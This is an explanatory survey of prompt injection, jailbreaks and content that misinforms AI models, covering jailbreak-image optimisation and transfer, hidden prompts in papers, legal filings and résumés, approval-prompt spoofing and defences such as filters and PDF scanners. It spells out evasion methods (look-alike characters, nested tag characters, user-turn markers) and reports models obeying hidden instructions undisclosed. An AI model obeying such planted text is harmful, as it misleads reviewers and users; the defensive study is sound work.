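A printed note that makes a robot put fruit in the wrong basket is a prompt injection, because the model follows a stranger's instructions. A contract whose extracted text says 10 days where the page says 60 contains no instructions to the model, but it can still cost the client money. A user who shows a chatbot a specially made picture to get help with malware is attempting a jailbreak, which deceives no other person. These cases break different rules and need different defences, although people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out.

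### Three ways a model can fail

In a *prompt injection*, the model obeys the wrong party. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of a file in one sequence, and nothing enforces a boundary between them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls the result a "confused deputy" problem, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own permissions. For example, a dishonest supplier who cannot read a company's email could trick the company's AI assistant into misusing its access to that email.

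*SoK* (2026), a catalogue of injection techniques, adds that an attack is an injection only if the attacker's text overrides an instruction from the application or the user, regardless of how the text is worded. An injection need not produce anything dangerous. For example, if an attacker makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, the bot breaks the shop's rules but does not go against the model's safety training.

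In a *jailbreak*, the model breaks its developer's rules by doing something it should refuse. The attacker is typically the user, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so the model is obeying the person it is supposed to serve.

An attacker can also *misinform the model*, which then answers honestly about the wrong content while still following its instructions and safety rules. Authority laundering does this with altered photographs, and Li's spreadsheet with the misleading number format does it with ordinary Office features.

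| | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Misinforming the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The model obeys the wrong party | The model does what it should refuse | The model answers honestly about the wrong content |
| Who is deceived | The model, about whose instruction it is following, and usually the user | Often nobody, though the model may misjudge the request | The model, about what the file shows, and then whoever trusts the answer |
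| Whose rule is broken | The user's or operator's | The developer's | None that the model was given |
| Is an instruction needed? | Yes, from the attacker | Yes, usually the user's own request | No |

One attack can combine prompt injection and jailbreaking. *The Promptware Kill Chain* treats injection as the way into a system and jailbreaking as a later step that removes the model's restraints, so a hidden instruction in a web page may also contain a jailbreak. The boundary between the two terms is not fully settled. *The Promptware Kill Chain* counts making a model break its operator's instructions as part of jailbreaking, whereas *SoK* classes the theft of an operator's confidential instructions as an injection.

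Disguising an image to evade a content filter can have the same result as a jailbreak, but it works by misinforming the model about the image. Zhang and colleagues took ten sexually explicit photographs that three image generators had refused to turn into cartoons. They altered the photographs to match pictures of dolls and teddy bears, and the generators then accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the toy. The output broke the developers' policies, but the generators seem to have misread the photographs as harmless toys, so training them to refuse explicit requests more firmly would not have helped.

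### Is hidden content only a delivery method?

Since OWASP counts both hidden and visible instructions as prompt injection, a company that follows its list might conclude that hidden content doesn't need separate attention. The argument runs as follows:

1. An attack through a file does harm by making the model do something its user or operator did not ask for.
2. It can do this because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data.
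3. Hiding the attacker's text affects only whether a person notices it, not how the model processes it.
4. Hidden content is therefore only a way of delivering prompt injection, and a cure for prompt injection would also cure the problem of hidden content.

The third premise is largely true of extracted text, because white text produces the same tokens as black text. It is less true of pictures, since the attack by Chen and colleagues worked on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 only when a person could also read the added text fairly easily. That attack would still work if the person and the model saw exactly the same thing, so injection is a problem even when nothing is hidden.

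The first two premises fail for attacks that carry only false facts. In Li's number-format attack, the assistant answers the user's question with the stored figure instead of the displayed one. It does only what the user asked, and it correctly treats the figure as data. A model that perfectly separated data from instructions would give the same wrong answer. This is not a rare exception, since none of Li's five attacks contained an instruction and most of the trials succeeded.

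Defining an injection as any planted content that changes an answer would make the argument's conclusion true by definition, but it would also cover a supplier who prints a false claim in ordinary black type. Preventing a model from following a third party's instructions does not prevent it from relying on that party's false claims.

An operator can limit what untrusted content can make an assistant do, for example by letting the assistant read invoices but not pay them, or by requiring separate confirmation before any payment to a new bank account. These limits work whether the attacker's text is hidden or visible, and whether it gives an order or a false account number. For an agent with access to money or email, they may matter more than classifying the attack correctly.

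Limits on tools help much less when the answer itself does the harm. An assistant with no tools can still tell a pregnant woman that a dangerous drug is safe, and a manager may rely on its mistaken summary when approving payments. Such limits also do little against a jailbreak in which the user only wants text. The argument is therefore a reasonable guide to designing agents, but it doesn't account for these harms.

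### The quiz question that was not on the page

A small demonstration from November 2026 is a borderline case between prompt injection and misinforming the model. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge. A second version of the PDF looked the same, but its extractable text contained a sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation. Claude and Codex each received both versions in separate sessions, with a request for a complete worked answer sheet.

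Both assistants solved the sixth question when it was in the file, and neither invented one when it was not. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the question was not on the printed page and that it had included the question for completeness. Codex also mentioned the discrepancy and said it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

The altered PDF contained other hidden text that had much less effect. It included an instruction for any AI to identify its maker and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and a request for a phrase from *The Shining*. Neither assistant visibly complied with any of these. The file also listed two of the visible questions in reverse order, but both assistants answered them in the printed order.

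The grammar of the sixth question does not show whether it was data or an instruction. It was phrased as a command to solve an equation, but so were some of the printed questions, which the user wanted the assistants to answer. The assistants had reason to answer any of the questions only because the user had asked for answers to "the quiz". Whether they were authorised to answer the sixth therefore depends on whether "the quiz" meant only the printed page or everything in the file.

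Howard presents the result as a form of prompt injection, in which outside content changes what an agent treats as its task. However, it probably doesn't meet the condition in *SoK*, because the hidden question did not override the user's request, and both assistants still completed the visible quiz. More accurately, the file misinformed them about how many questions the quiz had. The request for a signature, which both assistants ignored, was much closer to an injection because it fell outside the user's task.

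Both assistants also disclosed the extra question. Li and Liu and Ming would not count such an answer as a successful attack, since the user can see that something is wrong. Howard ran each version only once per assistant and did not control how either product processed the PDF. The four answer sheets show that this can happen, but not how often.

The same mechanism could cost a company money if the task were different. Suppose the company tells an agent to pay every invoice in a PDF, and the extracted text includes an invoice that isn't visible on the page. The hidden invoice doesn't need to contain a command to the AI, because the company has already told the agent to pay, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would miss it.

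### Pictures that jailbreak a model

Jailbreak research with images began with the perturbation methods used for misrecognition, but the attacker aims at the model's answer instead of at what it perceives. With full access to a model, software searches for the image *x* that makes

Σ log *p*(answer | *x*, request) as large as possible.

The sum covers a set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies, and *p* is the probability that the model gives that answer. The software can start from a photograph and limit how much each colour value can change, or start from random noise with no limit.

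Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used altered images to make safety-trained models produce abusive text. The automated text attacks available at the time were too weak to do this reliably. Images are easier to optimise than text because an attacker can change a colour value slightly and measure the effect, which isn't possible with a word.

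In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues optimised a single image using a small collection of derogatory sentences. The image made the model comply with many harmful requests, including ones that were not used to make it. Researchers call such an image *universal*.

FigStep, which Yichen Gong and colleagues published the same year, needs no optimisation. The attacker puts each harmful request into its own picture, as the heading of an unfinished list, and types only an instruction to complete the list. A safety check that focuses on typed text may miss the request.

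Jailbreak images do not usually involve a mismatch between what the model reads and what a person sees. Anyone can read the text in a FigStep image, and a user who uploads an optimised image already knows its purpose. The image has no reviewer to deceive unless the platform's moderators check uploads.

FigStep's results vary widely by model. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it raised the average success rate on five open models from 41% to 67%. But the pictures seem to have hindered the attack on one of them, a version of LLaVA, which already complied with 80% of the plain requests but with only 48% of the FigStep pictures.

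### Why jailbreak images often fail on other models

An optimised image matters most if it also works on models whose weights the attacker cannot access. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on more than 40 open models. Their images always worked on the model they were optimised against, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but worked no better on a ninth.

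The attack did transfer, at least partly, to near-copies of the attacked model. When the researchers tried the image on versions that had started out identical but received extra training data, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target together produced nearly full success on most targets. But the image failed completely on a version trained in two stages instead of one, which suggested that the link between the encoder and the language model affects whether an attack transfers.

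That link is the *connector*, a small network that converts the encoder's output into numbers the language model can use. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that connectors explain the failures. Two models may give the same answers while storing information in different internal coordinates, like two maps of a town drawn at different angles, where moving towards the top of each map leads to a different place.

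They worked this out for a simple case in which one network's coordinates are a random rotation of the other's. If the attacker chooses the most damaging push for the first network, the average size of its effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is about

√(2 / (π*H*)),

where *H* is the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates this is roughly 1%, and half the time the push has the opposite effect to the one intended.

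Gupta and colleagues also examined real models, which differ by more than a rotation. After the connector, no two of the models they compared represented the same pictures in similar ways. The attack did transfer when they skipped the connector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model directly. Text jailbreaks transferred too, although success on individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The experiments covered only models with a separate connector, so they are weaker evidence about models that process images and text together from the start.

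Misrecognition largely avoids this obstacle. An attacker who makes a photograph of a dog look like a cat to the encoder does not need to know how a particular connector represents cats, because the developer has already trained the connector to translate cat images correctly. A jailbreak image that looks like noise has no such meaning for the connector to translate, and its effect depends on how one model happens to respond to particular numbers. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the reliable transfer of misrecognition to visual representations that many models share.

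Other explanations account for only part of the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that there are so many possible images that the software easily finds one that works on only one model. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels can take about 10^2,000,000 forms, compared with at most about 10^100 for a typical text attack. But images that cause misrecognition have just as many pixels and still transfer between models.

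Chen and colleagues note that a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, while a model with *N* tokens in its vocabulary can write *N*^*L* different answers of length *L*. This helps explain why images optimised on one model rarely make another model produce an exact tool call. The explanation applies less well to jailbreaks, because many different answers would satisfy a harmful request.

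*Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes a jailbreak that directly uses misrecognition. An attacker alters harmless-looking images so that their encoding matches that of harmful content. This requires access to the vision encoder but not to the language model.

### What tests on newer models show

Later work has weakened the conclusion that jailbreak images do not transfer between models. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) reported success rates of up to 93% on certain models with a single image. When they optimised an image against several models at once, they also found some transfer to models outside that group.

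Cui and colleagues improved transfer between models by randomly moving, rotating and resizing the image during optimisation and by penalising fine noise. They also rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. As they added these constraints, letter-like shapes appeared in the image. This supports the shared-meaning explanation, because an image that works on many models has to contain something many models can recognise.

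An image made on one small open model raised the average success rate on five others from 41% to 71% on one set of requests. Part of that gain came from the accompanying text, which told the model how to begin its answer. On LLaVA, the text worked slightly better without the image.

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial models in September and October. They made two different jailbreak images, then searched for a curved path between them along which every image still works. To attack another model, they trained two small classifiers on that model's past responses, one to predict whether it will refuse and the other to predict whether an answer will be harmful.

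The table gives success rates for the two methods on commercial models.

| Model | Study | Without the attack | With the jailbreak image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Cui and colleagues | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Cui and colleagues | 28% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Cui and colleagues | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Not reported | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Not reported | 47% |

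Cui and colleagues' image raised the success rate by 10 to 14 percentage points, but the three commercial models they tested are all small, cheap and now old. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the strongest evidence that images can still jailbreak recent models. FigStep succeeded on only 17% and 20% of the same requests.

The newer figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model might have answered some of the fairly mild requests, such as those for legal or financial advice, without any image. Cui and colleagues left legal, financial and health advice out of one of their own tests for this reason. But removing those three categories barely changes the newer averages, which become about 40% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Gemini.

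This also isn't transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense, because the attacker first has to collect many responses from the target. Removing the classifier that predicts refusals cut the success rate from 70% to 39% on one open model and from 79% to 56% on another. However, a rival method, FORCE, which tries to make an image depend less on the quirks of one model, reached 66% and 75% on the same two models. Plain requests succeeded about 5% of the time. Jailbreak images can therefore transfer well between some recent open models, though the evidence for closed ones is weaker.

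GPT-5.6 looks more resistant in a broader test of jailbreaks. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in August that its testers found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. The image attack's highest success rate on GPT-5.6 was 61%, for requests that violated someone's privacy, so it would not have met that standard. A model can therefore give harmful answers to a large share of requests even when testers find no universal jailbreak for it.

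## What human review can and cannot catch

Models don't reliably resist these attacks, so many organisations have a person check the file, the answer or both. This works only if three things are true:

1. The reviewer sees what the model reads.
2. The reviewer notices what is wrong.
3. The reviewer can stop the result before it does harm.

Academic peer review is a good test of these premises because authors have tried the attack there and researchers have measured it. A journal or conference sends each paper to other researchers, who recommend whether to publish it. Many venues forbid reviewers to give papers to a chatbot, partly because the papers are confidential, but some reviewers do it anyway. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a leading AI conference, involved AI.

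### The prompts found in July 2025

In July 2025, reporters from Nikkei Asia found 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review, that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Ten days later, *Nature* reported 18 such papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identifies four types of prompt, from a simple order to be positive to a detailed framework for the whole evaluation.

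*Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces the idea to a public social media post by an Nvidia researcher in November 2024 and a paper posted the following month.

People could find the hidden prompts by reading the papers' LaTeX source. Authors who post on arXiv often upload this source, which anyone can download, and the command that turns the text white is plainly legible there. Conference reviewers usually receive only the PDF, according to *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a computer scientist's post on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

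Some authors defended the practice. A professor at Waseda University told Nikkei that the prompt was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Another author, interviewed for the Blog of the APA, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens unless someone breaks the rules. ICML, another large AI conference, responded to this kind of argument by saying that offering a bribe is misconduct even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

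Lin's more specific objection is that the prompts consistently asked for something that would benefit the author. Someone who only wanted to expose a reviewer could have asked for a recipe instead. The interviewed author agreed in hindsight but pointed out that a reviewer who saw a recipe would notice the trap and work around it. That is true of a recipe, but a made-up citation would not stand out and would not improve the paper's chances.

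Hidden prompts have continued to get past reviewers. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported one in a published biomechanics paper, which the publisher, Taylor & Francis, has since retracted. The publisher said the paper breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found another in a preprint by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore" and zooming in on the result. The prompt was in tiny letters that exactly matched the colour of a graph. In each case where the method of discovery is known, someone looked at the text the software would extract as well as the page.

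### Whether the prompts change a review

A hidden prompt in a paper doesn't necessarily affect the review. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the arXiv prompts on GPT-4o with two papers that ICLR had rejected. Over five reviews of each, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. GPT-4o still listed weaknesses, although the prompt had told it not to.

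The team then wrote stronger prompts. Each began with a marker that opens the user's turn, so that the model might treat the hidden text as part of the reviewer's request. Four researchers supplied requests that a reviewer short of time might type. The team tested each prompt on GPT-4o in 1,040 trials (26 rejected papers, four requests and ten repeats). The most effective prompt raised the average rating from 7.93 to 9.79.

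The starting figure also shows leniency, since human reviewers had rejected all these papers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found the same leniency in 1,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. Simple hidden prompts raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without any hidden prompt, which leaves an author little to gain from adding one.

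Results also depend heavily on the model. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 15 kinds of hidden prompt on 13 models in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. They hid the prompts in one-point white text in a corner of the last page and asked each model to score the paper on seven criteria, such as novelty and soundness. Eight open models reviewed 200 documents, including 30 conference templates with no scientific content, and five commercial models reviewed 50.

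The most effective prompt raised the acceptance rate of Mistral Small, an open model, by 86 percentage points. None of the 15 prompts raised the rate for GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by at most 13 points. Some prompts that claimed expert support or a consensus in the paper's favour lowered the score. However, the prompts were not tuned to GPT-5, so an author who adapted one to that model might have done better.

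In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a 2026 study in the medical journal JAMA Network Open, Choi, Jun and colleagues also measured how a hidden sentence recommending acceptance affected the criticism in a review. They made four versions of one urology paper, three of which had a deliberate flaw in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the paper 30 times under each condition, with and without the hidden sentence.

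The sentence raised the rate of acceptance recommendations from 0% to nearly 100%. Telling the models to be strict did not change Claude's or Gemini's recommendations. With that instruction, GPT-4o mini almost never recommended acceptance, but it asked for only minor revisions every time.

The share of reviews that identified all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. This could matter more to a human reviewer than the inflated verdict, because a list of serious flaws might have made them question that verdict. But the study used only one paper and three small models that were already old when the study came out.

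### When the assistant reports the hidden text

A reviewer who can't see the hidden text may still learn about it from the assistant. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots 180 medical papers as Word files. After each chatbot recommended accepting or rejecting a paper, the team added white text asking for the opposite and resubmitted the paper. The recommendation changed in 84.4% of the 720 cases.

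They then repeated the test with a request that told the chatbot to ignore and report any recommendation inside the paper. The rate fell only to 76.8%, and they concluded that a warning does not meaningfully help.

That conclusion leaves out what the reviewer learns. If the chatbot reports the hidden text, the reviewer can discount its recommendation, and the attack has failed by the standard Li and Liu and Ming use. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's totals, which are sometimes only enough to give a range.

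| Chatbot | Changed, no warning | Changed, with warning | Reported the text, with warning | Changed without reporting it, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% | 38–39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% | 40–54% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% | 0–1% |

Reading the whole answer would almost always have alerted a reviewer to the manipulation when the model was Claude, but never when it was GPT-4.

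The overall rates are also a poor measure of what a dishonest author could achieve. Such an author would want a recommendation, but 643 of the 720 hidden instructions asked for rejection because the chatbots had recommended most of the papers at first. Instructions to recommend the paper changed 31 of 77 verdicts with the warning, down from 58 without it. The team didn't repeat the reviews without hidden text, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between answers.

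### Seeing the content and still missing the problem

Manipulation can succeed even when the reviewer sees everything the model reads. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes software that rewrites a paper's abstract in ordinary visible text, without changing the science, until AI reviewers rate it higher. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time and raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and cost a dollar. A human reviewer would see nothing suspicious, because the result looks like normal editing.

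A mistaken judgment is also harder to spot than a wrong payment term, which a clerk can check against the page. If an assistant calls a weak paper excellent, the reviewer can't check that against a single line and has to evaluate the whole paper. A reviewer who used the assistant to avoid that work is unlikely to do it.

People often fail to spot altered pictures. In a 2017 study by Sophie Nightingale and colleagues, people recognised manipulated photographs of everyday scenes only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those edits changed what the picture showed, for example by adding or removing an object. A perturbation aimed at a vision encoder doesn't change the subject of the picture, so a person may have even less to notice.

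Volunteers in Quiring and colleagues' study missed most of the pictures hidden by strong scaling, and those in Dai and colleagues' study rarely picked out the subtler of two altered web pages. Both groups knew to look closely, and Dai and colleagues' volunteers had two pages to compare. An employee checking product photographs has neither advantage and probably misses more.

### Conferences that hide text to catch reviewers

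Conference organisers have since used hidden text themselves. They put an instruction in each paper for chatbots to include certain phrases in their reviews, then search the reviews for those phrases. Collu and colleagues had tested similar ideas. In 78% of trials, GPT-4o followed a hidden instruction to replace some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. It followed a hidden instruction to mention an irrelevant theorem in 35% of trials.

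ICML used such a trap in 2026, following the method in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI entirely, and only reviewers who had accepted that policy could be penalised. For each paper, software chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000.

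The random choice protects honest reviewers. Suppose a review happens to contain 20 of the listed phrases. The chance that these include both of the phrases chosen for that paper is about

(20 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 72 million.

The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging any review at the conference at 0.0001. They also had a person check every match, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

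The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people. ICML deleted those reviews. Each paper's designated reviewer reviews other people's work in return for the paper being considered, and ICML rejected 497 papers because their designated reviewers had broken the rule.

The trap probably missed many others. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The trap caught 506 people, about 3% of ICML's 17,000 reviewers, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the ban covered only some of those reviewers. The survey also counted any use of AI, while the trap works only if the chatbot follows the instruction and the reviewer keeps the chatbot's wording. In ICML's tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

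NeurIPS, a third large AI conference, hid instructions in its papers later in 2026 and met more resistance, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing eight papers, sometimes converts PDFs to Word, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, reversing his decision only after he found hidden text in a second paper and read about it online. Auer noticed the hidden text and acted on it, as a human reviewer is supposed to, but he was initially wrong about who had put it there.

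Auer also objects that a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers, thinks the approach puts too much blame on reviewers and leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replies that researchers gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of receiving pasted AI reviews.

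The case for ICML's version is fairly strong because the reviewers had agreed to the rule and the hidden instruction, unlike the authors' prompts, did not call for a particular verdict on the paper. NeurIPS's version is harder to defend on the available evidence. The phrases it reportedly used include "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write, and a prompt repeated across papers lacks the protection of a random choice. The organisers say they can't discuss the details without making the trap less effective, and they tell reviewers who ask about the text not to penalise the paper.

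Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, propose that editors check a paper for hidden text from its authors before adding their own. The editor would then at least know who wrote which hidden text. But any such trap depends on a weakness that the makers of assistants ought to fix, and it will stop working if they do.

### A court filing and résumés

In August 2026, a court in Connecticut found instructions hidden in a legal filing. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had put three-point white text throughout the document telling any AI system to agree with it. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that someone working for the court noticed the document had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the instructions had no effect.

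Human review worked here partly because the method was clumsy and the white text left a gap between paragraphs. Text outside the page's edge, or a font with a false character table, would have left no gap.

The plaintiff called the filing an "audit" and argued that either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the instruction, or an AI system would encounter it and so reveal that the court used one. The court's discovery of the instruction disproved the first half of this argument. In the second half, the plaintiff ignored the possibility that an AI system might follow the instruction without anyone noticing. An audit also would not have needed to ask for a favourable answer. Judge Walter Spader Jr. wrote in the decision imposing sanctions that a filing's integrity depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". A hidden message also denies the other side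 the chance to respond.

Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned about this a year earlier, according to Techdirt. Lawyers then tested the idea and found that only some models pointed out the hidden text.

Job applicants use the same trick on recruitment software. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was detecting hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scanned with AI. One recruiter found an instruction to ChatGPT after changing all the text in a résumé to black. As with the research papers, these discoveries came from examining the file, and someone who only read the résumé on screen would have missed the text.

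### What the user approves

A reviewer who notices a problem in time must also be able to stop the result. With an agent, this often means answering an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take an action such as running a command or sending an email. The user sees the prompt, but the software carries out the tool call. If the two differ, the user may authorise something they have not seen.

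In September 2025 the security company Checkmarx demonstrated an attack on Claude Code that it called Lies-in-the-Loop. Text planted in outside content led the agent to surround a dangerous command with a long, harmless-looking explanation. The approval prompt included the full command, but its length and layout meant that in a terminal window the command scrolled out of sight, and the user saw only the reassuring text and the question of whether to proceed.

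Direction controls and look-alike letters could also disguise a command or a web address in the prompt. If the model writes the description of its own action, a successful injection can make that description false too.

A safer approval prompt takes the recipient, amount or command directly from the tool call, shows it first and makes invisible characters visible. Even this does not help if the false information entered before the tool call. A manager may approve a payment to a false "new" bank account for a supplier because the prompt describes the payment accurately.

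### What a reviewer could check with the model input

The experiments on peer review mostly assume that the reviewer never looks at the extracted text, a limitation that Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. An assistant could show the reviewer that text, though how much this would help depends on the attack.

| What the assistant shows | What the reviewer could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
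| The extracted text | White text, a false payment term, a missing footnote, slides in the wrong order | Look-alike letters, persuasive but ordinary wording |
| The text with invisible characters marked | Instructions in tag characters, words broken up to evade a search | False claims in normal characters |
| The image after resizing | Instructions that appear when the image shrinks, small print that has become illegible | A perturbation that changes what the model perceives |
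| The exact tool call | A wrong recipient, amount or command | A wrong account number that the reviewer also believes |

A reviewer without this display can copy the document into a plain text editor or search it for suspicious words. These checks are quick and worth doing. But the reviewer's software may extract different text from the assistant's, as Liu and Ming's tests showed, so only the operator can show what reached the model.

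Keyword searches are also easy to evade. Collu and colleagues replaced letters in their hidden prompts with look-alike characters and split up the telltale words. The prompts still worked, and Brown's search for "Ignore" would have missed them.

Long documents are also harder to check. A clerk can compare a one-page invoice with its extracted text, but few people would do the same for a 200-page contract, especially if they were using an assistant to avoid reading it. The reviewer would need software to find the passages where the extracted text differs from the page.

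## Defences that give the model the same view as the person

Before a model answers, software can reduce the difference between what a person sees on the page and what the model receives. The simplest tools delete characters that screens don't display. The most thorough approach discards the extracted text and gives the model only a picture of each page.

### Deleting invisible characters

A few lines of code can remove every tag character from a text before the model receives it. This stops ASCII smuggling whatever the hidden message is, and it takes almost no computation. But *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post by security engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows that a commonly suggested version of the code can fail.

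The programming language Java stores each tag character as two halves. An attacker can put one complete tag character between the two halves of another. When a filter deletes the complete one, the halves on either side join to form a new tag character, which stays in the text if the filter runs only once. AWS recommends a filter that repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. This filter also deletes stray halves, because some models can rejoin them.

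The code breaks a few flag emojis, but that is a minor problem. Its bigger weakness is that it deletes only tag characters. Data hidden in zero-width characters or variation selectors gets through, and an operator can't delete all of those because some ordinary text needs them. No filter of this kind removes a false payment term written in white letters, because the characters themselves are ordinary.

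### Filtering out hidden text

To remove white letters, a filter has to examine how the file displays them. For web pages, an operator could reuse the browser checks that Khodayari and colleagues used to count hidden injections. If the filter kept their contrast threshold, it would also delete some readable grey text.

PDF filters have caught only some hidden text. Among the extractors that Liu and Ming tested, only OpenDataLoader advertised protection against prompt injection. It removed text of near-zero size, text squashed to zero height and text in a switched-off layer. It missed the other eight kinds of hidden text they tested, including white, transparent and off-page text. It also passed on text from a false ToUnicode table, where there is no hidden text to remove.

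Kimi's service seems to filter whole blocks of text. It usually left out a hidden paragraph, but it often let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line, which is enough for an attacker to change a bank account number or an amount.

Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that flags suspicious PDFs without changing them. It ignores the wording and looks for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement labels, unpainted text and incomplete fonts. It flagged the test files for all 25 of their extraction gaps, but they had written each rule to detect one of those gaps. On samples from someone else's attack toolkit, it flagged five of seven. The other two used metadata and zero-width characters, which the scanner does not look for.

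The table shows how often the scanner flagged ordinary PDFs.

| Structure | 5,000 web PDFs | 4,722 academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| False or replacement text | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Undrawn text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Unclear reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

A company that received 10,000 PDFs like the web sample would have to check up to about 270 of them. The scanner takes under 0.3 seconds per file, so it is a quick way to choose which PDFs need a closer look. Liu and Ming advise against using it alone to block files.

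A trained detector can also consider the wording. The best one that Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested used both a PDF's structure and its text. In all 973 pairs in their main test, it gave the file with a hidden instruction a higher score than the matching harmless file. But they trained it only to find instructions, so there is no reason to expect it to catch a hidden false fact.

### Rebuilding what the person sees

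Li's Prism, published in November 2026, works out what Word or Excel would display and gives the model only that. For a file *f*, the reconstructed view *C*(*f*) is

*C*(*f*) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(*f*))))).

Prism collects all the text in the file, removes what the default view hides, applies display rules such as number formats, and joins the pieces in order. Whether it keeps a piece of text can depend on context. For example, it removes white text only if the page is also white, and it includes a footer only if the main document refers to it.

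Prism can resolve most of these questions from the specification for Office files, without rendering the page. This takes about half a millisecond per document, compared with 63 milliseconds for the popular extractor markitdown.

The specification doesn't determine where a floating text box will appear or the order in which a person will read the boxes on a slide. In these cases, two separate programs draw the document, and a vision-language model reads both pictures. If the two readings match, Prism accepts the result. Otherwise, it marks the passage as ambiguous. This step takes about 12 seconds. Nearly every presentation needs it, but only about 21% of Word documents and 4% of spreadsheets do.

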